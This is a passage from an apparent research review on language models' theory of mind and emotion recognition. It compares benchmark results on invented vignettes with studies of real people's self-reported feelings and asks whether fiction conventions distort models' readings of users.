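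In the last kind, the test-taker chooses the best response. In one of Schlegel and colleagues' examples, a coworker tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. He starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options range from listening until he is calmer to starting on the handover at once. The answer key comes from a theory of conflict management that specifies when each of five strategies is appropriate.

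### Who decides the answer

The story about the curtains does not state whether Lisa knew they were new. When Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 about such stories, it recognized that the listener would be hurt but often replied that the story did not state what the speaker knew, which counted as a wrong answer. When they asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly.

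GPT-4's first reply would have been reasonable if Lisa were a real person, since she might have known about the curtains and been rude. It was wrong only because test writers always make the speaker in a faux pas story ignorant. A test-taker who recognizes the genre can therefore be certain that Lisa didn't know, even though an acquaintance of a real Lisa couldn't be.

Answers based on a theory can also differ from those most people would give. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to fill in 20 background stories and combined their parts into 1,280 questions, half of them with a computer-generated face. They collected answers from 567 people, about 20 for each question. In one set of text-only stories, the theory's label depended on whether the outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. People chose the same emotion as the majority of other participants 69 percent of the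 time, but chose the theory's label only 41 percent of the time. Chance was 25 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore scored GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 against the majority answer instead of the theory. The table shows some of Claude 3.5's results on text-only stories, along with how often individual people agreed with the majority.

| What the test-taker had to infer | People | Claude 3.5 | Guessing |
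|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in stories about goals and control | 64% | 62% | 25% |
| Whether the character felt in control | 73% | 87% | 50% |
| Outcome, in stories about safety and expectation | 76% | 89% | 50% |
| Whether the outcome seemed safe to the character | 70% | 61% | 50% |

A model that agrees with the majority more often than a typical person does has learned the common view of emotions well. That view is the best available standard for what Amy feels, but it is only a prediction of what a user feels, and the user can contradict it.

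### Taking and writing emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel and colleagues gave five standard emotional-intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56 percent. On the test with the item about Alfonso, the models averaged 78 percent and people averaged 60 percent.

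Some people may have scored badly on these tests because they were careless, and the comparison groups for two of the tests were Australian undergraduates, who may not represent adults in general. But the answer keys came from theories and experts, so an answer marked wrong may still describe what someone would feel. Someone in Alfonso's position, for example, might well feel joy. Given Gandhi and colleagues' result, a model can probably beat people partly by knowing the theory better than they do.

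Models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because several of the tests are available online. Schlegel and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, including the correct answers. They gave 467 people an original test and its new version. The two versions were equally difficult on average, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. In a separate study, readers judged that 88 percent of the new scenarios were not very similar to any original.

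The researchers regard this as evidence that ChatGPT-4 has accurate knowledge about emotions, and the model did do more than repeat memorized answers. But to write such a test item, a model has to invent a situation and choose details that lead readers to the intended emotion, as a short-story writer does. It could have learned to do this from fiction, whether or not those details would be good evidence of the same emotion in real life.

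Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, examined whether models combine several facts about a situation or rely on one. They wrote 432 vignettes based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. The settings were a game show, a business deal and a relationship. The vignettes differed in what the two people chose, whether the character thought the result was fair, and whom the character held responsible.

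Four models, three of them small, picked the emotion that appraisal theory predicts 52 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing among the six options. When a vignette said that the character found the outcome unfair, some models, notably Gemma 7B, rated anger highly whatever the outcome was. Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as a shortcut in which the models infer anger from unfairness and ignore the rest of the situation.

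Such a shortcut would resemble an emotional convention, but the finding can be interpreted another way. If a character considers an outcome unfair, anger is a sensible guess even if the character benefited from it. Yeo and Jaidka also used theory to decide which answers were correct, and Gandhi and colleagues found that theory can differ greatly from people's judgments.

### False-belief tests since 2023

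Early successes on false-belief tests led some researchers to suggest that theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that changes a person would consider trivial could make GPT-3 fail. For example, when the box and basket were transparent, so that Sally could see where the marble was, the model still gave the answer that fits the usual story.

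These failures were less decisive than they first appeared. When Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on altered versions, they also failed half of the alterations. Other researchers found harder cases with ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which it is hard to track who knows what. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on these stories, but training models on similar ones raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

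Because Ullman's stories are public, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones with the same kinds of alteration for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The newer models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini passed most of the new stories, but nearly every model failed on two kinds of alteration.

In one of the difficult stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu can see the flower when he comes back, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest, explaining that this was a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the scene, not because they have memorized the usual answer. Whichever explanation is right, Claude gave the usual ending for such stories and missed that Adu could see the flower. If the claim about fiction is correct,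 models should make a similar error with users, though these stories come from psychology and not from novels.

A model can also do better than people because it lacks a human bias. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone else will look there. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 judged these chances almost perfectly, without this bias.

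### Which tests still distinguish models

The standard false-belief test no longer distinguishes between strong models, and faux pas tests have little room left to do so. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 detected 92 percent of faux pas, compared with 95 percent for neurotypical adults.

The broadest survey, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. On tasks from existing benchmarks, average accuracy per question clustered between 90 and 100 percent. Models mostly scored between 80 and 95 percent on emotion, desire and non-literal language. They did worst at working out what someone else can perceive, with a median of about 20 percent.

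GPT-5.1 scored 96 percent on stories in which a character hides an emotion, but only 62 percent on a test of whether a character knows something, given what the character has seen. Children usually learn the second skill first. Tong and colleagues suggest that the order may be reversed in models because they learn about minds from patterns in language, not from perceiving the world. The scores may overstate GPT-5.1's ability, however, because it helped write most of the questions. The researchers also revised or removed questions when its answers differed from the human annotators'.

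Hidden emotion looks much harder on another 2026 benchmark. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in Chinese and English on 480 items written by experts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the strongest models.

| Model | Apparent emotion, Chinese | Hidden emotion, Chinese | Apparent emotion, English | Hidden emotion, English |
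|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 58% | 60% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 57% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 48% | 57% | 33% |

The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the feeling "grievance", but the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues report that models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for hurt, in both languages.

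A model that made this mistake with the late worker would read her irritation as hurt. We would expect this kind of error if models had learned from novels that curt replies conceal pain. But the junior colleague is invented too, and the experts decided what he felt. "Grievance" and "dissatisfaction" also overlap in meaning, so some of these errors may be disagreements about words.

Models also tended to overestimate the risk of a psychological crisis when the signals conflicted. Several models rated the risk as elevated for a user who complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a vacation. Post-training could easily explain this, since developers have good reason to make assistants cautious about people who might be in danger.

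In two further tests, models must use their understanding of other minds instead of just answering questions. In one, from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the model moves objects and characters between rooms until a character holds a particular belief. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. But its success rate varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which suggests that its grasp of belief is not fully general.

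*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players, each with a profession, try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In some games, only one player knows the other's profession and has to account for the other player not knowing theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match almost every time in these games, while most of the 14 models did so only 20 to 30 percent of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models were fairly small, so their failures are weak evidence about the best assistants.

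### Emotion datasets made from fiction

Researchers also train and test emotion classifiers on labeled text, and several widely used datasets consist of fiction. XED contains lines from film subtitles. DENS contains passages from Project Gutenberg and from Wattpad, the amateur story site that also supplied the text for *Empath*. MELD contains about 13,000 utterances from *Friends*, whose dialogue Quaglio found more emotional than real conversation.

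In all three, the labels come from people who read or watched the material. MELD's labels record what viewers saw in performances that writers and actors had designed to be understood. A classifier that relies on people showing their feelings as openly as the characters in *Friends* will do well on MELD but may do badly on work chat.

The same problem affects vignettes that don't come from novels. A test item might describe Maya, who is working late and tells an assistant, "I'm fine, just fix the table," and then ask whether she feels proud, hurt, joyful or amused. The item's writer chose the line because it implies something, and the question signals that there is a feeling to find. A model that has learned from novels that such lines conceal hurt will choose "hurt", which the answer key will mark as correct. If only 5% of real users who write this are hurt, the model's rule is wrong about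 the other 95%, but it still earns full marks on the test. Using fictional items to check whether fiction has misled a model is therefore circular, for the same reason as scoring the model against observers who share its conventions.

Some tests use fiction written by a model. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word. They then asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion. Llama chose the exact word 15 percent of the time, but the right one of six broad groups, such as anger or fear, 87 percent of the time. The correct answer was the word the researchers had given GPT-4o. The two models share ways of implying anger and fear, which they could have learned from similar text. Okawa and colleagues also ran studies with people, but this score doesn't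 involve anyone's actual feelings.

The circularity does not guarantee high marks, since the models did poorly on the experts' invented items about hidden emotion. High marks also do not necessarily come from novels, because psychology textbooks, advice columns and published tests contain many tidy examples of emotion too.

### The case for vignettes

Invented characters are useful to researchers because a vignette lets them change one fact and leave everything else alone. In a real conversation, many things change at once, and the person may not know or reveal what they feel. If Amy had wanted the private college, the same two letters would have made her happy. A model that only associated rejection with sadness would get one version of the story wrong. Gandhi and colleagues built their questions from such matched versions, so plot conventions alone can't easily explain the models' good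 results.

People also use this skill in everyday life. When a friend describes an argument with her brother, the listener works out how the brother probably felt without meeting him. Users ask assistants to do the same when they describe a boss's email or a partner's silence. Vignettes match these requests fairly closely, although a user's account may be one-sided.

Schlegel and colleagues add that people who know more about emotions come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. This supports using such tests on people more strongly than on models. People mostly acquire this knowledge by dealing with others, whereas a model can learn it from text without ever having to apply it to someone who might object.

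Lv and colleagues found that a model can do well on questions with fixed answers but poorly in supportive conversation. GPT-5 was one of the two best models on the questions, but when the models' supportive replies were compared, it ranked last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. It tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then offer a list of possible solutions. Kimi K2 did worse than GPT-5 on the questions but much better in conversation. However, these rankings measure how good the replies seemed, so a low-ranked model may have understood the person correctly but replied clumsily.

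The vignettes therefore test whether a model can work out how a person feels when it already knows their goals and beliefs. With the late worker's message, the assistant has to guess those goals and beliefs. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a summary of their study, Schlegel's team similarly cautions that emotion in natural conversation is often subtle and ambiguous.

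### From scripted to spontaneous emotion

To test directly whether skill with scripted emotion transfers, researchers could train one copy of a model on dialogue from *Friends* and another on an equal amount of spontaneous conversation, then give both the same messages from people who had reported their feelings. If the first copy inferred strong or hidden feelings more often than the writers reported them, the scripted training would be the likely cause. None of the benchmarks described here makes this comparison. El-Tawil and colleagues tested models on both acted and unacted speech, but had trained them on podcasts, so their results do not show what training on scripts would do.

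A less direct approach is to see how models that do well on stories perform with real people. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 adults and various assistants for *AttuneBench*. Participants discussed assigned topics, such as money or friends, and marked changes in their mood during the conversation, choosing from 20 emotion words. They reviewed these labels in the same session, so the standard for judging models is close to what they felt.

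Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations and predicted the labels. A model's F1 score is 1 if it predicts exactly the labels a person chose and 0 if it gets none of them. Ten models scored between 0.13 and 0.14. With partial credit for similar emotions, the best score was 0.28.

The models also had to predict which of two replies the participant would prefer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Older and weaker models had scored between 75 and 86 percent on Schlegel and colleagues' best-response tests, whose correct answers came from experts or a theory.

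These figures are not directly comparable. Choosing among 20 overlapping words, such as "jittery" and "nervous", is harder than choosing among five distinct ones, and marking a change of mood was optional during the conversation. A human reader of the same transcripts might also have scored low. The gap could mean that success with invented characters transfers poorly to living people, but a harder scoring method could also produce it.

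## How accurately models read real people's feelings

A low score when a model's guesses about a person's feelings are compared with the person's own report doesn't show that the model reads people badly, unless a human reader would do better with the same text. In the studies that make this comparison, models do about as well as human strangers, and sometimes better, though both are often wrong.

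Published scores vary widely, in large part because studies differ in what they count as a correct answer and in how much the writer or speaker had revealed. In one study, models named the writer's emotion less than a fifth of the time. In another, they judged speakers' feelings at least as accurately as people who had watched the speakers on video.

### GPT-4 as an average reader

In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch (2024) tested GPT-4 first on invented characters and then on real people's accounts of their lives.

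The invented characters came from 200 very short stories that other researchers had written, each to imply one of 20 emotions without mentioning the character's reaction. In one story, a student does badly on a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the readings it covered, and the section leader refuses to raise her grade. People who chose directly from the 20 emotions picked the intended one 65 percent of the time.

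GPT-4 and human participants rated the stories on appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was, whether a person had caused it, and whether it affected the character's opinion of herself. Tak and Gratch then trained a classifier to predict the intended emotion from ten of these ratings. It was correct 45.8 percent of the time with people's ratings and 94.5 percent with GPT-4's.

This does not mean GPT-4 understands feelings twice as well as people do. The human ratings came from many people who disagreed with one another, while GPT-4 rated each story eight times with only the character's name changed, so its ratings were more consistent and easier to sort. The correct answer was also the emotion the story's writer intended, as in most tests with invented characters.

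GPT-4's mean ratings of the stories correlated closely with people's, at 0.945 for pleasantness and 0.880 for how much the character expected the event. But GPT-4 attributed much more surprise to the characters than people did, and gave more ratings near the ends of the scales.

For the second study, Tak and Gratch used 1,200 accounts from crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people described events from their own lives, named the emotions they had felt, and rated the events on 21 appraisals. Five readers then tried to guess the writers' ratings, and Tak and Gratch had GPT-4 do the same.

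They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The table shows some of the results. The last row is a simple average of all 21 appraisals.

| Appraisal | Author and average reader | Author and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.911 |
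| Author's own responsibility | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.784 |
| Suddenness | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.766 |
| Urgency | 0.327 | 0.257 | 0.466 |
| Predictability of the consequences | 0.295 | 0.158 | 0.352 |
| Acceptance of the consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 was closer to the average reader than to the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Human readers were about as far from the authors as GPT-4 was, so this doesn't show that the model misses something about authors that people would notice. On pleasantness, agreement with the author was 0.813 for the average reader and 0.803 for GPT-4. On six appraisals, GPT-4 was slightly closer to the author than the readers were.

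The comparison also favors the readers because it combines the opinions of five people. Individual readers agreed only moderately with one another (average alpha of 0.43), so a single reader would probably have matched the author less well than the group did, and perhaps less well than GPT-4.

Some appraisals were hard for everyone to judge. An account usually makes clear whether an event was pleasant and who was responsible for it, but it is much less likely to reveal whether the writer had come to terms with the consequences. Tak and Gratch note that this depends more on the individual. Similarly, a reader can tell that the late worker does not want a misaligned column in her table, but not whether she is resigned to it.

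GPT-4 agreed with the people who described the events only slightly less than human readers did. The gap should have been much larger if novels had given GPT-4 a distorted picture of people that ordinary readers don't have. This is evidence against a large distortion of that kind, at least when people describe an event in their own words. It does not rule out a distortion that human readers share, since they read novels too.

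### Guessing the writer's own word

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called EXPRESS, built from 33,679 Reddit posts in which the writer had used a phrase such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. The researchers hid that word and asked 14 models to supply it. For example, the hidden word was "afraid" in a post by someone who had won a part in a film and worried that the director would discover they had no acting experience.

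The posts contain 251 different emotion words, so finding the exact one is hard. GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose chat models tested, did so 31 percent of the time.

Shu and colleagues also gave credit for words with the same basic meaning. They used a published word list to give each word a profile of ten yes-or-no answers, covering eight basic emotions and whether the word is positive or negative. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile. GPT-4o matched the whole profile only 39 percent of the time, but it usually got much of the meaning right. With partial credit for nearly correct profiles, it scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for random profiles.

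The test also partly measures skill at completing sentences. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that specializes in filling in blanks, found the exact word 32 percent of the time. Shu and colleagues compared the models with each other and with random guesses but not with people, so it's unclear how good 31 percent is.

Shu and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, three of the best models. The models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "grateful" and "frustrated", while the writers more often used plain words such as "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired". The models also gave "frustrated" or "anxious" where writers had put "disheartened", "irritated", "restless" or "panicked".

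The models also often chose a milder word than the writer had, such as "afraid" for "terrified" or "angry" for "furious". A model that treated people as being as emotional as the characters in *Friends* should tend to choose stronger words instead. But the models also often chose "grateful" where the writer had put "thankful", and Shu and colleagues consider gratitude the deeper feeling. The errors alone do not show whether the models learned these tendencies from novels, other text or post-training.

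Some of these errors may not be misreadings. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different profiles, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted the post better, without telling them which was which. For this comparison, GPT-4o had first seen four similar posts with their answers, which raised its accuracy. By majority vote, the experts chose the model's word 97 times, chose the writer's 89 times, and judged both equally good five times. In the other 22 cases, each expert gave a different answer.

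All three experts made the same choice for only 36 percent of the posts. When they preferred the writer's word, their most common reason was that it fitted other words in the post. Their reasons for choosing the model's word were more often that it was more specific or closer to the textbook definition of the emotion.

Writers are still the better authority on their own feelings. But if experts who read the whole passage prefer the model's word about half the time, the passage often does not contain enough information to identify the right word. Many of GPT-4o's errors were guesses a careful human reader might also have made.

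### Models compared with human strangers

Li and colleagues had 123 social media users label the emotions in their own posts. They also compared models with people, showing both groups the same screenshots and having them choose from the same 27 emotions plus "neutral". The five models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5.

The comparison uses three measures. Precision is the share of a reader's labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader found. The F1 score combines them:

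F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, one author introduced a pet dove and labeled the post with excitement, love and optimism. A reader who chose love and joy would have a precision of one half, a recall of one third and an F1 of 0.4.

Li and colleagues calculated the three measures for each emotion and averaged them:

| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
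|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who differed from the author in age, gender or race | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Readers of the same age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models found more of the authors' emotions than the human readers did, and the models' labels were just as likely to be right. People who shared the author's background did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

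The method may have exaggerated the models' advantage. Li and colleagues combined the labels by majority vote, among three readers in each human group and among the five models. If only one reader noticed that an author was optimistic, the vote removed "optimism". The models mostly agreed with each other more than the people did, so they probably lost fewer labels this way. Individual readers had an average recall of 0.35 to 0.39, which suggests that voting lowered the human groups' recall.

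Li and colleagues found that many of the posts with the worst mismatches contained emotional language but had been labeled "neutral" by their writers. Both models and human readers read emotion into these posts, an error that resembles the one the late worker's assistant would make if it inferred hurt from her message. But the same group of posts included most of the labels that the researchers suspected were careless, so some of the writers may not have felt neutral.

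*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) studied empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's judgment of someone's feelings matches that person's own. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were given only the transcripts of videos in which people recounted complex emotional events from their lives. Of the 127 students who took part, some read the same transcripts and others watched the videos, which gave them the additional advantage of the speakers' faces, gestures and tones of voice. The models were as accurate as the students or more so, for both positive and negative emotions.

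An assistant may make mistakes because it can't see or hear the user. This result suggests that this limitation matters little when someone tells an emotional story at length, because the words alone can reveal a great deal. Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not use all the information in the words. The students were also judging strangers on video, and might have tried harder with a friend.

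Models can estimate a person's feelings more accurately than individual people do without detecting anything that people in general miss. Suppose a speaker rates her sadness at 5 out of 10, and five strangers guess 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. A model that has learned to predict the average guess will output 5.6. This is closer to her rating than any of the strangers' guesses, because their errors mostly cancel out in the average.

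This would explain how GPT-4 could resemble the average reader in Tak and Gratch's study while models beat human readers in the other two. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it keeps the ones people share. If all five strangers guess 8 because they misread the same phrase in the same way, the model will answer 8 too.

### Why the scores look so different

The lowest accuracy comes from *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 accounts from ISEAR. In that older survey, people described times when they had felt each of seven emotions. Where an account named the emotion, the researchers hid the word. The models matched the survey's label only 12 to 18 percent of the time.

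These models could answer with any word, which makes an exact match less likely. They also received a description of the writer's supposed age, gender and culture with each account. The low figure is therefore hard to compare with results from tests that offered a fixed list.

| Study | What the models read | Standard | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Accounts of emotional events | The survey's emotion label | 12 to 18% correct | No comparison |
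| Shu and colleagues | Reddit posts with a word hidden | The writer's exact word | 31% correct (GPT-4o) | No comparison |
| Li and colleagues | Social media posts | The author's labels, from 28 options | F1 of 0.40 | F1 of 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Tak and Gratch | Accounts of events in people's lives | The author's appraisal ratings | Alpha of 0.46 | Alpha of 0.50 (average of five readers) |
| Oded and colleagues | Transcripts of emotional stories | Empathic accuracy | Equal to people or better | 127 students |

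Models score low when they have to find one particular word, and their results look better when they rate a feeling or an event on a scale. If someone writes that they were terrified and a model answers "afraid", an exact-word test marks this completely wrong, while a test using a fear scale would record a small error. In Shu and colleagues' study, the same GPT-4o predictions scored 31 percent, 39 percent or 0.71, depending on the scoring method.

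An assistant rarely needs the exact word for a user's feeling. To decide whether to mention the user's mood, it has to know roughly how bad the person feels and about what, so the rating studies are closer to its job. But a small rating error can still matter if it makes mild irritation look like distress that needs a response.

The texts also differ in how much they reveal. The people in Oded and colleagues' videos were describing emotional experiences. The Reddit posts or excerpts in EXPRESS averaged 259 words, and each included at least one emotion the writer had chosen to name. El-Tawil and colleagues found that models did best when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. All of these studies except Li and colleagues' overrepresent people who had a feeling and were willing to report it. People who ask for help fixing a table are a different population, and most of them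 may have no feeling worth mentioning.

Most of the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores could understate what assistants can do now.

### Users in live chats

The best evidence on newer models comes from AttuneBench, in which 11 adults marked their own changes of mood while talking to an assistant. Ten of the 11 models predicted these labels almost equally badly, including GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large, a model from 2024. When Lubrano and colleagues gave partial credit for similar emotions, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.276, but the much more capable Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.255.

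Models with such different abilities probably all did equally badly for a shared reason. The messages may not have contained enough information to tell what people felt, or the 20 emotion words may have fit those feelings poorly. Some sensible predictions may also have counted as errors because marking a change of mood was optional.

Timing could matter too. Some participants said informally that they had described past events as if they were still happening. A model could correctly infer how someone felt during an argument last year but be wrong about how they felt while typing about it.

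A small test suggests that the task is hard for people too. Three people read seven of the conversations and predicted which replies the participants had preferred. They were right 50 to 72 percent of the time, and the best model averaged 66.5 percent. The test covered preferences, not emotions, and seven conversations are too few to rank people against models.

Models were less accurate when a conversation went badly for the user. Lubrano and colleagues compared participants' moods before and after each chat. The models' average score with partial credit was 0.195 in the 40 conversations where negative feelings had clearly increased and positive ones had not, and 0.287 in those where positive feelings had increased and negative ones had not. If this holds more widely, assistants are less accurate about users who feel worse after talking to them.

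After each conversation, participants also said whether their emotions had been explicitly stated, implied, mixed, or unclear and changing. GPT-5.4 predicted their answer correctly 22.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The task is similar to judging whether a user who writes "I'm fine, just fix the table" means it or is hinting at something else. Other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the questions about whole conversations, so not all models fail this way.

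Of the ten topics, romantic relationships had the lowest scores for recognizing emotion. That is a little surprising if models learn about feelings from novels, since romance was the largest genre in BookCorpus. But the differences between topics were small, and Lubrano and colleagues point out that participants may have been more guarded about their love lives.

Researchers have tried giving models more information, with little effect. Lubrano and colleagues gave models the participant's psychological profile and mood before the chat, but most models' overall scores did not improve. Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o full Reddit posts averaging 1,353 words instead of excerpts averaging 353, and its accuracy on exact words went from 34.8 to 34.6 percent.

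None of these attempts gave the model a record of how the person usually writes, so they do not show whether missing information causes the errors.

### Differences between groups

An assistant that is fairly accurate on average could still misread some groups much more than others. The clearest difference in AttuneBench was between participants with and without a mental health diagnosis, and it appeared in all 11 models. With partial credit, the models averaged 0.310 for the six people who reported no diagnosis and 0.202 for the five who reported one or more, such as anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD.

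Five people are too few to represent everyone with a diagnosis, particularly as some participants contributed dozens of conversations and others only a handful. One or two people whose moods were hard to follow could have produced much of the difference. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the emotion words may be a poorer fit for how participants who reported anxiety or depression express their feelings. But on another part of the test, which asked what the assistant's replies had done, the models did better with these participants than with the others.

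Human readers did slightly better with authors like themselves, but when Li and colleagues added each author's age, gender and race to the models' instructions, the F1 scores changed by a statistically significant but negligible amount and the median stayed at 0.4. The study had too few authors in each group to show whether models read, say, older Black women less accurately than young white men.

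Malik and colleagues tested how such facts affect a model's predictions by changing them while keeping the account the same. They made 315 descriptions of a writer from eight cultural groups, four genders and six age ranges, with each of the three categories optional. They turned each predicted emotion word into intensity scores from 0 to 1 for eight basic emotions, and measured how the scores changed.

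All four models predicted less intense emotion overall when the researchers described the writer as coming from a "Confucian" culture, the study's label for a group of East Asian societies. With Llama 3, this description lowered predicted anger by 0.035 on its own and by 0.041 when combined with age and gender. Describing the writer as female raised predicted anger by 0.007 on its own but lowered it by 0.006 when combined with other details.

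Most of these changes are small, and the reversal for women suggests that the effect of gender is not stable. But the changes show that a model can interpret identical words differently based on information about the writer. An assistant that stores a user's age and country might infer less anger from one person's complaint than from another's, even if both were equally angry.

The experiment does not show whether models are less accurate for real people from these groups, because the descriptions were not the writers' actual backgrounds. A prediction that moved away from the survey's label might have been right for someone who fitted the description. Malik and colleagues report that the changes broadly match published findings about group differences, with exceptions such as the Confucian description. Even a correct generalization about a group may not apply to an individual user.

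Testing accuracy across cultures would require people from each culture to report their own feelings. Li and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, as did Lubrano and colleagues, whose participants were all native English speakers. None of these studies compared dialects either. A model might mistake a blunt phrase for anger when it is ordinary politeness in the writer's dialect. It would then consistently misread a whole community, and an average score across all users could hide the error.

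## Whether fiction causes the errors

The fourth premise is that models misread how users feel because they apply fiction's conventions outside fiction. No one seems to have tested this directly. There is evidence that attitudes in novels can affect a model's answers, and that a model fresh from pretraining writes stories with too much conflict. But the mistakes recorded in finished assistants fit other explanations at least as well.

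### How a convention could carry over

A model that knows how upset people talk can still misjudge them if it uses the wrong base rate, which is the share of people in a setting who are upset to begin with. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If upset people are three times as likely as others to say "I'm fine," then:

odds of being upset, given the phrase = 3 × odds of being upset beforehand

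In an example with invented numbers, the phrase triples the odds that someone is upset. If half the characters in a dramatic scene are upset, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75 percent chance. If one person in ten in a work chat is upset, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25 percent chance. A model that applied the base rate from drama to the work chat would conclude that the late worker was probably upset when she probably was not.

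A model could also replace the factor of three with one learned from fiction. Novelists pick lines that reveal something, so upset characters might be ten times as likely as others to say "I'm fine." Even with the correct rate of one upset office worker in ten, a factor of ten would give a 53 percent chance that a worker who says "I'm fine" is upset.

Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests how this could happen. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern typical of that one. The patterns came from stories about invented characters, but they also appeared when the model was about to answer users. The pattern for "sad," for example, became more active after messages about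 a loss. Patterns from dialogues between a person and an assistant closely matched those from dialogues between two named characters.

The model therefore seems to use much the same mechanisms for characters and users. Expectations learned from fiction could carry over to users, but the shared mechanisms do not show that they do. People also have a single concept of anger for friends and film villains, yet they do not expect both to be angry equally often.

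Sofroniew and colleagues also found a pattern for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. Researchers could check whether this pattern activates on messages like "I'm fine, just fix the table" from users who later report that they were fine. If it regularly did, that would be good evidence of carry-over from fiction.

### The register objection

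The main objection to blaming fiction is that a model that recognizes a work chat should use the base rate for work chats. Pretraining encourages this, because a model that predicted a confrontation at the end of every office exchange would predict those exchanges badly. If the objection is right, a model could be trained on any number of novels and still interpret office workers' emotions correctly.

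Models adjust their reading of a line to its context. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user wrote that things with their partner had been either "really hard" or "really good," and then described the same anniversary party. In the later stages of processing, the "happy" pattern differed between the two versions even where the words were identical. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" pattern more active, although the user still sounded cheerful. These tests changed facts in the message rather than the kind of conversation, so they support the objection only indirectly.

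A model may also recognize the register only partially, and even modest uncertainty can produce a noticeable error. Suppose a model assigns a 20 percent chance that it is reading something like a dramatic scene and an 80 percent chance that it is reading an ordinary work chat. Its base rate of upset is then a weighted average of the rates for the two, 18 percent, and "I'm fine" raises the chance of upset to about 40 percent. The right answer for a work chat was 25 percent.

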